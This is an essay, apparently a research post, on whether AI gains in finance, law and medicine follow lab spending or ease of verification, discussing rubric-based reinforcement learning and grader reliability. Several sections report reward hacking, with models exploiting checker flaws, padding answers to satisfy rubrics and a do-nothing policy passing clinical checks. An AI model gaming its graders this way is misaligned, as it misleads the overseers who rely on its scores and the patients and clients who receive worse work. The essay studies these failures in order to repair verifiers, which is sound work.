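Patel considers the reply that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy of the model learn it separately for each customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but most jobs also depend on knowledge particular to one company. He describes a dinner where a biologist talked about examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that "we could easily train for that". Patel believes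 the researcher but thinks the answer misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will build a separate training programme for every such task.

Patel was writing about how far away human-like AI is, not defending the investment explanation, but his argument implies a version of it. If every skill needs its own training, a model's skills will be the ones somebody paid to train. Investment could not cover every skill, though, because there are far more than anyone can afford to train. Patel also describes the training as practice on verifiable outcomes, so the spending he has in mind produces skills that are at least partly checkable.

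This case assumes that training carries over poorly from one kind of work to another, which some people dispute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the claim that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, and concludes that data shortages will slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Other sceptics point out that models keep improving at mathematics and computer security, although the labs do not seem to employ large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to produce training data. This is evidence against expert labour as the main cause of improvement. It is weaker evidence against the wider claim that abilities improve where labs focus their attention, since the labs trained heavily on mathematics.

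If training carries over well from one field to another, models will improve at finance and law whether or not labs hire bankers or lawyers, and the dates and sizes of the labs' purchases will explain very little of the improvement.

### Does the money follow the ability?

The main objection to the investment explanation is that it may reverse cause and effect, since labs might put money into abilities that already work. Code fits this account well. In May 2025 Sonya Huang, a partner at Sequoia, said that coding had reached "screaming product-market fit" (Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2025*, 2025), meaning that customer demand was already very strong. Barber and Denain say that demand for coding tasks continues partly because training on them has already produced clear gains.

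The way reinforcement learning works supports the same conclusion, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Spending more on this method therefore cannot give a model an ability it shows no trace of.

But the same interviews show that labs do not simply invest in what models already do well. One person said that a lab might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The tasks worth buying are those the model can do occasionally, and training could plausibly have caused a rise in the pass rate from 3% to 70%.

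For whole fields, comparing dates is the best way to tell whether spending causes improvement or merely follows ability. If spending merely follows ability, a field's scores should start to climb before the labs hire its experts and continue at about the same rate afterwards. If spending causes the improvement, scores should climb faster once the labs release a model trained on the experts' work.

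This test has two weaknesses. The public dates lag behind the actual investment. Project Mercury was already under way when Bloomberg revealed it, so a rise in finance scores a few months before that report would not count against the investment explanation. The labs may also be good at spotting fields that are about to improve anyway, perhaps because a small trial went well. In that case, the hiring would come before the gains without causing all of them.

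### Predictions for finance, law and medicine

If investment drives progress, gains in a profession should begin after spending on it begins, larger spending should bring larger gains, and similarly difficult work that nobody has targeted should lag behind. The table applies these predictions to the spending known so far.

| Field | Known spending on the model itself | What should happen | What would count against it |
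|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Physicians' feedback to OpenAI, from about the start of 2024 | The earliest gains, largest in the kinds of answers the physicians judged | Scores on those answers rise no faster than scores on other professional work |
| Finance | Project Mercury, under way by October 2025; OpenAI's plan of September 2026 to train on licensed data | Faster gains on banking tasks in models trained after each date | Banking and untargeted office work improve together |
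| Law | Lawyers hired through suppliers such as Mercor, for unknown sums | The slowest gains, until a lab makes a larger effort | Law keeps pace with finance and medicine |

OpenAI's 2026 plan is the cleanest test of timing, because OpenAI promised to train its models on the data in the future and so gave a date before which there should be no effect.

The prediction about size is harder to test without figures for spending by field. It also does not mean that doubling the spending would double the gain. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the total computing power used for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a million-fold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. That estimate concerns models in general, and a single profession might respond faster. But if returns diminish even half as steeply, a lab could double its finance budget and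 see little change in the scores. The ranking of the fields is therefore safer to predict than the size of the gaps between them.

Comparing the work a lab targets with work it doesn't can separate the effect of spending from spillover. In an invented example, a model completes 20% of a set of banking tasks and 20% of a set of insurance tasks. A lab then hires bankers but no insurance specialists, and a year later the model completes 50% of the banking tasks and 40% of the insurance tasks. Because insurance rose 20 points without specialists, the bankers can account for at most 10 of the 30 points gained in banking, not all 30, as it would seem from the banking scores alone.

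Tests can distort this comparison. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, said that labs probably fit some of their training to tests inadvertently, because "people take inspiration from the evals" on which they want a new model to look good. Patel liked the idea that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers", who chase the score as a model might. Labs may therefore train toward a well-known finance benchmark, and its scores would then rise faster than their models' usefulness to a bank. The fairest comparison would use tasks the labs have never seen, in both the targeted field and the neglected one.

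## The case that ease of checking decides which abilities improve

Chess shows that a good verifier is not enough to produce an ability, which is consistent with the verifiability explanation. In its strongest form, the explanation is that a lab trying to improve an ability will make little progress, however much it spends, if nobody can tell quickly and reliably which of the model's attempts are good.

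Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to share part of this view. On Patel's podcast he said he was 90% sure of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. In the passage quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, his main remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He had almost no such doubt about code. His forecast can't show how training works, but he helps decide where Anthropic's money goes, and he doesn't sound sure that money will be enough.

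### Wei's five conditions

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* starts from the fact that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, take much longer to do than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take longer to check. Anyone can quickly invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it makes people healthier.

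Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, each of which speeds up reinforcement learning for a different reason.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is. If two graders disagree, they push the model in opposite directions and part of the training cancels out.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes seconds. The model changes a little after each batch of attempts and makes the next batch in its changed state, so a slow check holds up every later step.
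3. Scalable to verify: a lab can check many attempts at the same time, and so learn from thousands of tasks in one run.
4. Low noise: the score closely tracks the real quality of the work, so the model moves towards better work and not towards lucky or flattering work.
5. Continuous reward: the verifier can rank solutions. If all sixteen attempts fail a pass/fail test, the training program has nothing to reinforce, whereas a graded score still shows which failure came closest.

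Speed and scale matter most for cost. A single training pass over 1,000 tasks, with sixteen attempts at each, produces 16,000 attempts to check. A test program that takes two seconds per attempt would check them all in about nine hours on one computer, or about five minutes on a hundred. An expert who takes half an hour per attempt would need 8,000 hours, which would cost $1.2 million at Project Mercury's rate of $150 an hour.

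Random grading errors do the most harm on tasks the model rarely gets right. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are good and the grader misjudges one attempt in five at random. On average it approves 3.2 of the good attempts and 2.4 of the 12 bad ones, so 43% of the work it rewards is bad. If only 1 attempt in 16 is good, the share rises to 79%. Random errors cancel out over enough attempts, though the extra attempts take more compute. Systematic errors do not cancel out. If a grader gives long answers higher scores, the model learns to write long answers, and further training makes the problem worse.

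Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than his reasoning. He observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so the solved benchmarks would be verifiable even if the law were false. His better example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. It has produced new mathematical results on problems that meet all five conditions, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. But AlphaEvolve can work on a single problem, while a model for lawyers has to handle contracts it has never seen. Mathematics more broadly fits the law well. Models have advanced quickly there with little commercial demand, and software such as Lean can check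 a finished proof, as *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points out.

### Somewhere to practise

Karpathy's version of the idea focuses more on the setting in which a model practises. In a November 2025 post that Willison reproduced, Karpathy wrote that the setting has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one. In a line quoted in O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, he contrasts AI, which easily automates what you can verify, with older software, which "easily automates what you can specify".

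"Rewardable" covers most of Wei's conditions. The other two requirements add to them, because a task with a perfectly clear outcome may still allow only one attempt. A lab can copy a software project, let the model break it and delete the copy. But a doctor can't return a patient to their condition before treatment and try a different drug, and a lawyer can't make the other side forget a negotiation and start again.

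Simulation avoids some of these difficulties. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the AI model of that name, describes thousands of simulated workplaces filled with documents and professional software. Everything runs locally, and each attempt takes place in a sealed copy that the training system can restore to the same starting state. An earlier version of the model, which is no longer being trained, grades the attempts. A lab can therefore meet Karpathy's first two requirements through engineering. The third is harder to meet, and labs mainly try to do so by training on expert-written rubrics.

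### A spreadsheet, a contract and a treatment plan

Parts of the same job differ in how well they meet Wei's conditions. The table applies the conditions to one typical task from each profession. A three-statement financial model is a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow together. A contract mark-up is a lawyer's proposed changes to the other side's draft.

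| Condition | Three-statement financial model | Contract mark-up | Treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes for the arithmetic. Bankers differ over growth forecasts. | Partly. Lawyers differ over how much risk a client should accept. | Partly. Guidelines settle common cases, and doctors differ over patients with several illnesses. |
| Fast to verify | Seconds for the formulas, years for the forecast | Seconds for cross-references, an hour or more for a senior lawyer's reading, years for a court ruling | Seconds for doses, weeks to years for the patient's health |
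| Scalable to verify | Yes for the formulas | Only for the mechanical parts | Only for the mechanical parts |
| Low noise | Yes for the totals. Surprises can wreck a sensible forecast. | No. Deals succeed despite bad clauses. | No. Patients recover despite bad plans. |
| Continuous reward | Yes. Software can count errors and measure how far a forecast missed. | Partly. A reviewer can count missed problems but has no scale for wording. | Partly. Some results, such as blood pressure, come as numbers. |

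Software can confirm that the spreadsheet's assets equal liabilities plus equity in every forecast year and that its closing cash matches the cash flow statement. Developers already train on work of this kind. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) mentions Spreadsheet-RL, a project that uses paired workbooks and a running copy of Excel. But a spreadsheet that balances can still mislead. Suppose a company will produce $100 million of cash next year and the banker discounts future cash at 9% a year. If the cash grows by 2% a year forever, the company is worth about $1.43 billion (100 ÷ 0.07). At 3% growth, it is worth about $1.67 billion. Both versions pass every automatic test, and the $240 million difference comes from a growth assumption that no program can grade.

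For the contract, a program can check that every defined term has a definition, that each cross-reference points to the right clause and that any statute or case the lawyer cites exists. But a real source may not support the claim attached to it. O'Reilly describes how Tim Bray, a software developer, read an AI-generated biography of himself and found that some of its references did not support the text. Only Bray was likely to notice many of the smaller errors. A lawyer would therefore still have to read the cited case. No program can tell in advance whether the argument for a change to the contract will persuade the other side.

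In medicine, software can check that a dose falls within the safe range or that a doctor has ordered the test a protocol requires. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) built a training environment around such rules, such as ordering potassium when a patient's blood potassium falls below a threshold. Clinical experts are needed when the rules are written into a 1,340-line checking program, and again only when a protocol changes. The program can grade any number of attempts. The paper describes these tasks as administrative work that carries out standing orders, so they don't cover the judgement that went into the orders or the patient's later health.

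Even simple checks can go wrong. On an earlier benchmark of the same tasks, a program that did nothing passed 41.7% of the time because many of the patients needed no action. When the researchers trained a model on it, within 200 steps the model no longer passed any case that required action. They rebalanced the cases, which cut the do-nothing program's pass rate to 8.9%.

### Expensive to check, slow to settle, or in dispute

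"Hard to verify" covers several difficulties, and money helps with some of them more than others.

Some work has a clear answer that takes a lot of work to establish. Suppose a model reads 500 contracts and lists the ones that let the other party walk away if the company changes hands. Two careful lawyers would agree on the list, but somebody has to read all 500 contracts to confirm it. A lab can pay for that reading once, keep the list and use it to grade every later attempt. Wei recommends this kind of preparation, which is like adding an answer key to a mathematics problem. AI should improve at this type of professional work soonest after code.

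In other work, the outcome is known only later, such as whether a patient survives five years. A lab with old records can limit a model to what the professional knew at the time, then compare the model's decision with what happened. But the records show results only for the choice the professional made. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

Experts disagree on some questions that no later event settles. Two good lawyers may differ on whether a client should fight over a liability cap or concede it to close the deal. Paying ten more lawyers for their opinions would let a lab measure the disagreement more precisely, but wouldn't resolve it. A lab can choose one school of thought and train towards it, but that choice doesn't show which view is right.

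*LLM verification* (2025) makes a different distinction, between qualities that depend on human judgement and those that depend on the outside world. Language models can often stand in for human judges, so the first kind becomes easy to check while the second stays hard. On this view, the persuasiveness of a legal argument may be easier to train than the soundness of a valuation. If enough lawyers record what convinces them, a model can learn to predict their verdicts, whereas bankers' approval doesn't make a growth forecast accurate. Both views can be right if the client is paying for persuasion. But a lawyer's job also includes being right, and a model trained to win over graders may learn to sound right even when it is wrong.

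### What customers can afford to check

Difficulty in checking also affects which AI products sell. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which a task passes safely to a machine only if two things are true: the machine does it more cheaply than a person, and a person can afford to check the result. They write the cost of checking as

cost = w × t ÷ S

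where w is the expert's pay, t is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge, and S is the expert's experience. The delay t runs from milliseconds for an error that a programmer's tools catch to years for a start-up investment. Experience cuts the cost, because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. But experienced people charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their skill, checking becomes dearer as the checkers improve. Where machine work is cheap and checking is unaffordable, the model predicts that firms will be tempted to use the work unchecked. The economists also warn against using AI to check AI, since the two may share the same blind spots.

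This is theory, without measured costs from any bank, law firm or hospital, but it does suggest a weakness in the investment explanation. Catalini and colleagues note that a person could judge the output of the first widely adopted AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. If customers pay first for what they can check, the revenue that Karpathy believes directs the labs' training depends partly on how easy the output is to check. The labs' heavy spending on code would then be partly a result of code being easy to check, and comparing budgets would understate how much ease of checking matters.

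*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its evidence comes from AI research, where agents have improved rapidly on tasks with a measurable goal. But when Kapoor's group had frontier agents write whole papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected them. That test was done at one point in time and outside finance, law and medicine, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than that the gap is growing.

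Standard tests may also hide part of the gap. METR's time horizon sorts tasks by how long they take people, but *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that a clearly specified two-hour problem and a vague one are probably not equally hard for a model. Test-writers prefer clearly specified problems because they are practical to score. If vagueness adds difficulty of its own, a horizon measured on such problems will overstate the length of ordinary professional tasks that models can complete.

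### Scoring the task before seeing the results

One could object that the verifiability explanation is circular. If people call a task verifiable only after AI has mastered it, no evidence could disprove the explanation. For example, they would call medical diagnosis hard to check until models did it well, then reclassify it as easy to check.

An experiment in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* shows how ease of checking can decide which abilities improve without anyone intending it. Twelve models released over three years each tried to reproduce a piece of AI research, and each attempt was scored against 14 requirements. On a simple pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker would have struggled to tell better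 from worse, so the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023. The experiment was small, with one task and three attempts per model, but it is also relevant to the papers that Kapoor's group tested, because a reviewer's rejection doesn't show whether the next model came closer.

Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring verifiability from the task alone, before looking at any model's results. Three measurements would mostly be enough: how long an expert takes to check a piece of work, how often two experts agree on which of two pieces is better, and how long it takes for events to show whether the work was good. Researchers could take all three using work by people, so the quality of AI's attempts wouldn't affect them.

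Nobody has published this for finance, law and medicine, but there is related work. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, on how much each involves carrying out work as opposed to evaluating it. It separately scored AI's capability on the same tasks. The two scores were only moderately related among desk jobs, so a score for a feature of the work need not simply reflect what AI can do.

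In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) rated 17,951 O\*NET tasks on eight features that suit a task to reinforcement learning, including how someone would verify the result, how easily software could simulate the setting and how often feedback arrives. They averaged the ratings into an index from 0 to 100, with physical tasks scoring zero. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56.1, slightly above business and financial ones at 50.4, but tax preparers score 70.9. Verification was one of the two lowest-rated features overall.

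The index doesn't fully avoid circularity, because the language models that did the rating have read a great deal about what AI is good at. Three different models produced nearly the same ranking of occupations, but they could share the same assumptions. The eight features also tend to rise and fall together, so the index can't separate verification from the other features.

Before seeing any training results, Mantravadi and colleagues sorted 20 types of clinical task by how well they expected reinforcement learning to work. They expected it to work well on decisions about a threshold, weakly on looking up a value, and hardly at all where the model had to supply an exact medical code it could not guess. They then tested this prediction by training Qwen3-8B, the small open model that the *ChessArena* team had also used.

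The model's pass rate rose only from 16.6% to 18.2%, while a version that imitated worked examples reached 34.1%. The paper treats the pattern across task types as consistent with its prediction, but the threshold decisions it reports individually gained only 0 to 4 points, and the largest gain, 21 points, came on a lookup task. Each type had only two to seven test cases, so any single figure is weak evidence. A firmer finding is that the model made no progress on the ten task types it had always failed before training, even though the checker worked. This matches what Barber and Denain heard about other training tasks.

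### Predictions for the three professions

If ease of checking decides which abilities improve, gains should concentrate in the checkable parts of each profession, whatever a lab meant to improve. The financial models that AI builds should balance reliably well before their growth assumptions can be trusted. Invented legal citations should become rare while legal arguments remain ordinary. In medicine, AI should follow dosing rules reliably before it can choose well between two reasonable treatments. If experts who had no part in the training found that the parts requiring judgement improved just as fast, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

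The same spending should also produce less improvement where work is harder to check. Paying experts to mark one round of 16,000 attempts costs $1.2 million. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task, that sum would cover the computing for about 500 training tasks that a program can mark for almost nothing. Outsiders can't calculate the gain per dollar without spending figures by field, but they can observe timing more easily. A jump in a hard-to-check field should follow a new way of scoring the work, such as access to a bank's records of which loans went bad, more closely than it follows a round of hiring.

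A rubric's mean-criterion score and its all-pass score should also diverge. For example, on a rubric with 16 mechanical criteria and 4 that require judgement, a model that meets the mechanical ones 98% of the time and the others 60% of the time would have a mean-criterion score of about 90%. If the criteria are independent, its all-pass score would be only about 9%. Meeting the mechanical criteria every time would raise the all-pass score only to about 13%.

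The two explanations lead to the most different predictions in law, because much legal work is open to dispute. If progress depends on how easily work can be checked, even a large effort by one lab should mostly fix errors in citations and cross-references, and senior lawyers should find the advice only a little better.

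## Turning professional judgement into a training signal

The prediction that senior lawyers will find the advice only a little better assumes that legal work stays as hard to check as it is now. Labs may be able to make it easier to check by paying lawyers to write down their judgement in a form that a program or another model can apply thousands of times. On this combined view, money improves an ability mainly by paying for a verifier, meaning an automatic way to check the work. Hiring experts who never help produce a verifier would achieve little, but a lab could make progress even in a hard-to-check field if it paid for a good enough one.

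Wei's advice to write an answer key in advance fits this view, although he notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that doing so sometimes helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps check whether somebody has named one, but it may omit a correct answer. Similarly, a lawyer can list the points a good legal memo should cover but can't foresee every good point it might make.

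Having experts write marking criteria in advance is also cheaper than paying them to mark every attempt, which would cost $1.2 million for a single training pass over 1,000 tasks. If lawyers, also paid $150 an hour, spent four hours on each task listing what a good answer must contain, the lists would cost $600,000 once. A model could then apply them in every later pass for the price of the computing. Ten passes with human markers would cost $12 million.

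### From a lawyer's checklist to a reward

Such a list is a rubric. Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses the same loop that taught models to fix bugs, but a rubric and a second model replace the test program.

1. An expert takes a task, such as a client's question, and writes criteria for a good answer, each with a weight.
2. The model in training answers the question several times.
3. The second model, called the grader, reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.
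4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total weight. The result, between 0 and 1, is the reward.
5. The training program makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a company has agreed to buy one of its suppliers, and the supplier's sales then collapse. The contract lets the buyer withdraw after a serious decline, unless the decline has hit the whole industry, which it has. The buyer asks whether it can withdraw, and the right answer is no. A five-criterion rubric would mark three memos on the question as follows.

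| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the buyer cannot withdraw | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Identifies the exception for industry-wide declines | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quotes the contract's definition of a serious decline | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the deadline for notifying the seller | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Recommends a next step | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
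| Reward | 15 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 11/15 = 0.73 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

The average reward is 0.58, so training moves the model away from Memo C, slightly towards Memo A and most strongly towards Memo B. But a client who followed Memo B would break the contract. The lawyer could put Memo A ahead, by 0.74 to 0.58, by raising the first weight from 4 to 8, but might not think to do so. Real rubrics are longer, which leaves more room for such oversights. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) averages about 36 criteria per case in medicine and 28 in law.

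### Results in medicine, banking and law

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was the first influential test of the method. The team, from the data supplier Scale AI, took about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and used a strong model to write a rubric for each. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric covers the formula, the smaller dose and the reason for the difference, so a grader can check an answer for this clinical caution.

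In another experiment, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows how its score depended on the training signal.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| One overall mark from the grader | 23.9% |
| One overall mark from a grader that could see a reference answer | 31.7% |
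| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped a lot, and those written by a model that could see one good answer worked at least as well as those written by physicians. If that holds elsewhere, a lab can build a verifier with less expert labour than a large hiring drive would suggest. The main weakness is that the same inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers both during training and in the paper's main tests, so anything that fooled it in training could also have raised the final score.

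The results nearest to paid professional work come from Mercor, which sells the expert data and owns the benchmark. APEX-Agents contains 480 tasks modelled on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes training an open model, GLM 4.6, on 874 similar tasks. The model passed 3.8% of the benchmark before training, and its pass rate then nearly doubled overall and tripled in corporate law. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) trained a newer version of GLM on almost 2,000 tasks and reported a pass rate of 26.6% in corporate law and a mean score of 54.8%, so the model met about half the criteria on average but completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

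By September, Mercor had raised the score of another open model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 16.11% to 27.29% by training it on 1,928 tasks (*Training frontier knowledge work agents*, 2026). At the prices Barber and Denain collected, those tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million, a small sum for a frontier lab. Mercor argues that the data mattered more than the algorithm, since training added 10 to 12 points and the best single change to the algorithm added 3.9.

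Some of the gain may have come from learning the benchmark's format, which the training tasks share. But most of the gain remained when Mercor gave the models a different set of tools, and scores also rose on Terminal-Bench, the command-line test. Training on office work can therefore improve coding, as well as the reverse. These open models were trained on a known amount of expert data, but they remain far behind the frontier. Mercor lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on its leaderboard but does not report how much similar data Google used.

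A repair Mercor made supports the verifiability explanation. Some tasks required the model to edit files, and a program compared the files before and after. The model could barely learn from these tasks until the engineers found that the program was extracting the files' contents badly and replaced it. The repair changed only the verifier and left the expert labour the same.

### What a random mistake costs

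Suppose a grader compares two attempts and picks the better one with probability p. Each right verdict moves the model one step towards better work, and each wrong verdict moves it one step away. The average gain per verdict is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 steps, so a grader that is right 70% of the time produces 40% of the gain a perfect grader would.

The scatter around that average hardly shrinks, because tasks and attempts vary no matter how good the grader is. Averaging over n comparisons reduces the scatter by a factor of √n, so a lab needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many comparisons for a signal 2p − 1 times as strong to stand out just as clearly.

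| Probability that the grader picks the better attempt | Average gain per comparison | Comparisons needed, relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 |

A field where graders are right 70% of the time needs about six times as much data as a field with near-perfect tests. The amount needed rises steeply as graders get closer to guessing, and at p = 0.5 no amount is enough.

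Experiments broadly support this, and some find that noise does less damage than the formula might suggest. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short Python problems and corrupted the test results. In their analysis, the signal shrinks by the same factor, 1 minus twice the error rate. When they reversed all the results for a whole group of attempts 20% of the time, the final score stayed within one point of the clean run. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it fell substantially. Errors applied to attempts or tests separately did more harm, with an error rate of 10% cutting the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86. The lead researchers work for Handshake, which sells training data and so benefits if imperfect checking is good enough.

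*Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly concluded, from theory and its own programming experiments, that random errors mainly slow learning down as long as the grader does better than chance. Such errors are the most favorable case for the investment explanation, because a lab can make up for them by buying more tasks and computing.

The formula requires p, a grader's accuracy, but labs can usually observe only how often graders agree. In *GDPval*, for instance, OpenAI assesses an automated grader by how often it agrees with human experts. Two independent graders who each pick the better of two answers with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time, and training on one of them takes about 2.4 times as many comparisons as training on a perfect grader. Mistaking the 71%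 for accuracy would raise that figure to 5.7.

The calculation depends on the graders being independent. If two graders share a mistaken belief, they will agree on every case it affects, and their agreement will make both look better than they are.

### Errors that graders share

Repeated grading reduces only the errors that differ between graders. If three independent graders are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, and adding more graders would raise that further. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right 70% of the time, and adding more graders who make those mistakes doesn't change that.

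AI graders tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. The task is far from law or medicine, but a lab that tries to make up for a mediocre grader with a panel of similar models should expect the same problem.

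Training makes shared errors worse because the model can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment it describes, researchers altered an arithmetic checker to accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. In another, a grader tended to approve anything that opened like a careful explanation, and 94% of the model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". Buying more of the same data only reinforces such a flaw.

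### Longer answers, worse advice

A model trained on rubrics can also satisfy the grader without tricking it and still get worse at the job. A year later, Scale AI re-examined its own method in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The study trained small models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one. Three frontier models that were not used in the training then checked the grader's verdicts.

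Under the weak grader, the medical model kept gaining credit for criteria it only appeared to meet. The panel rejected 39% of the model's newly gained credit early in training and 65% by the end. Usually the model had met half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right subject without making the required point. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The strong grader didn't solve the problem. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. An expert can list the facts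 an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger drop on medical advice. Training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But physicians had also written separate criteria to check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient. The training never used these criteria, and the model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a parent wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long answer.

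The cause was the weighted sum, as in Memo B. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more specific item added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not fix them, so length alone was not the cause.

Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in writing and ordinary conversation, where a single wrong decision matters less. The judges in both of these papers were AI models, so doctors would need to confirm the size of the drop. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that some aspects of quality decline while the total rubric score rises.

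Elsewhere the gains were mostly in what was easy to check. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model to follow complicated instructions. After training, the model met every criterion on 30 of 81 test prompts, up from 21, and its answers were a third shorter. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about facts and content stayed unmet. The verifiability explanation predicts the same pattern within each profession.

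These experiments have limits. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Frontier labs also have far stronger graders. Mahmoud's results suggest that stronger graders would reduce the problem but not remove it, since the strong grader roughly halved the loss of overall quality.

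### Repairing the verifier

The most direct remedy is a better rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the same criteria but groups them, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose the lawyer in the earlier example groups the first three criteria as legal analysis and the last two as practical advice. Memo A still scores 0.67, while Memo B gets no credit for legal analysis and drops to 0.33. Grouping moves the reward from a mean-criterion score towards an all-pass score, which is closer to how a client would judge the memo.

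The full method also adds to each group a description of a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's weight. With this addition, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, and the HealthBench score rose as well. The untrained model still scored much higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, although its cautious answers left out much of what the full rubrics required.

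Other researchers change the rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model does not train against a fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's mistakes to revise the criteria during training. In *Rubricon* (2026), models trained on automatically refined rubrics scored higher on unseen HealthBench questions than models trained on the best competing rubrics, at every point measured. These scores came from expert-written rubrics, so the test could not reveal faults that the refined rubrics share with them.

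A second approach is to have a program check whatever it can and use a rubric for the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a study in which mixing program-checked and rubric-marked questions worked better than using either alone. The closest finance example is *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment company Vanguard. It describes training a model to reword questions so that a search system finds the right documents.

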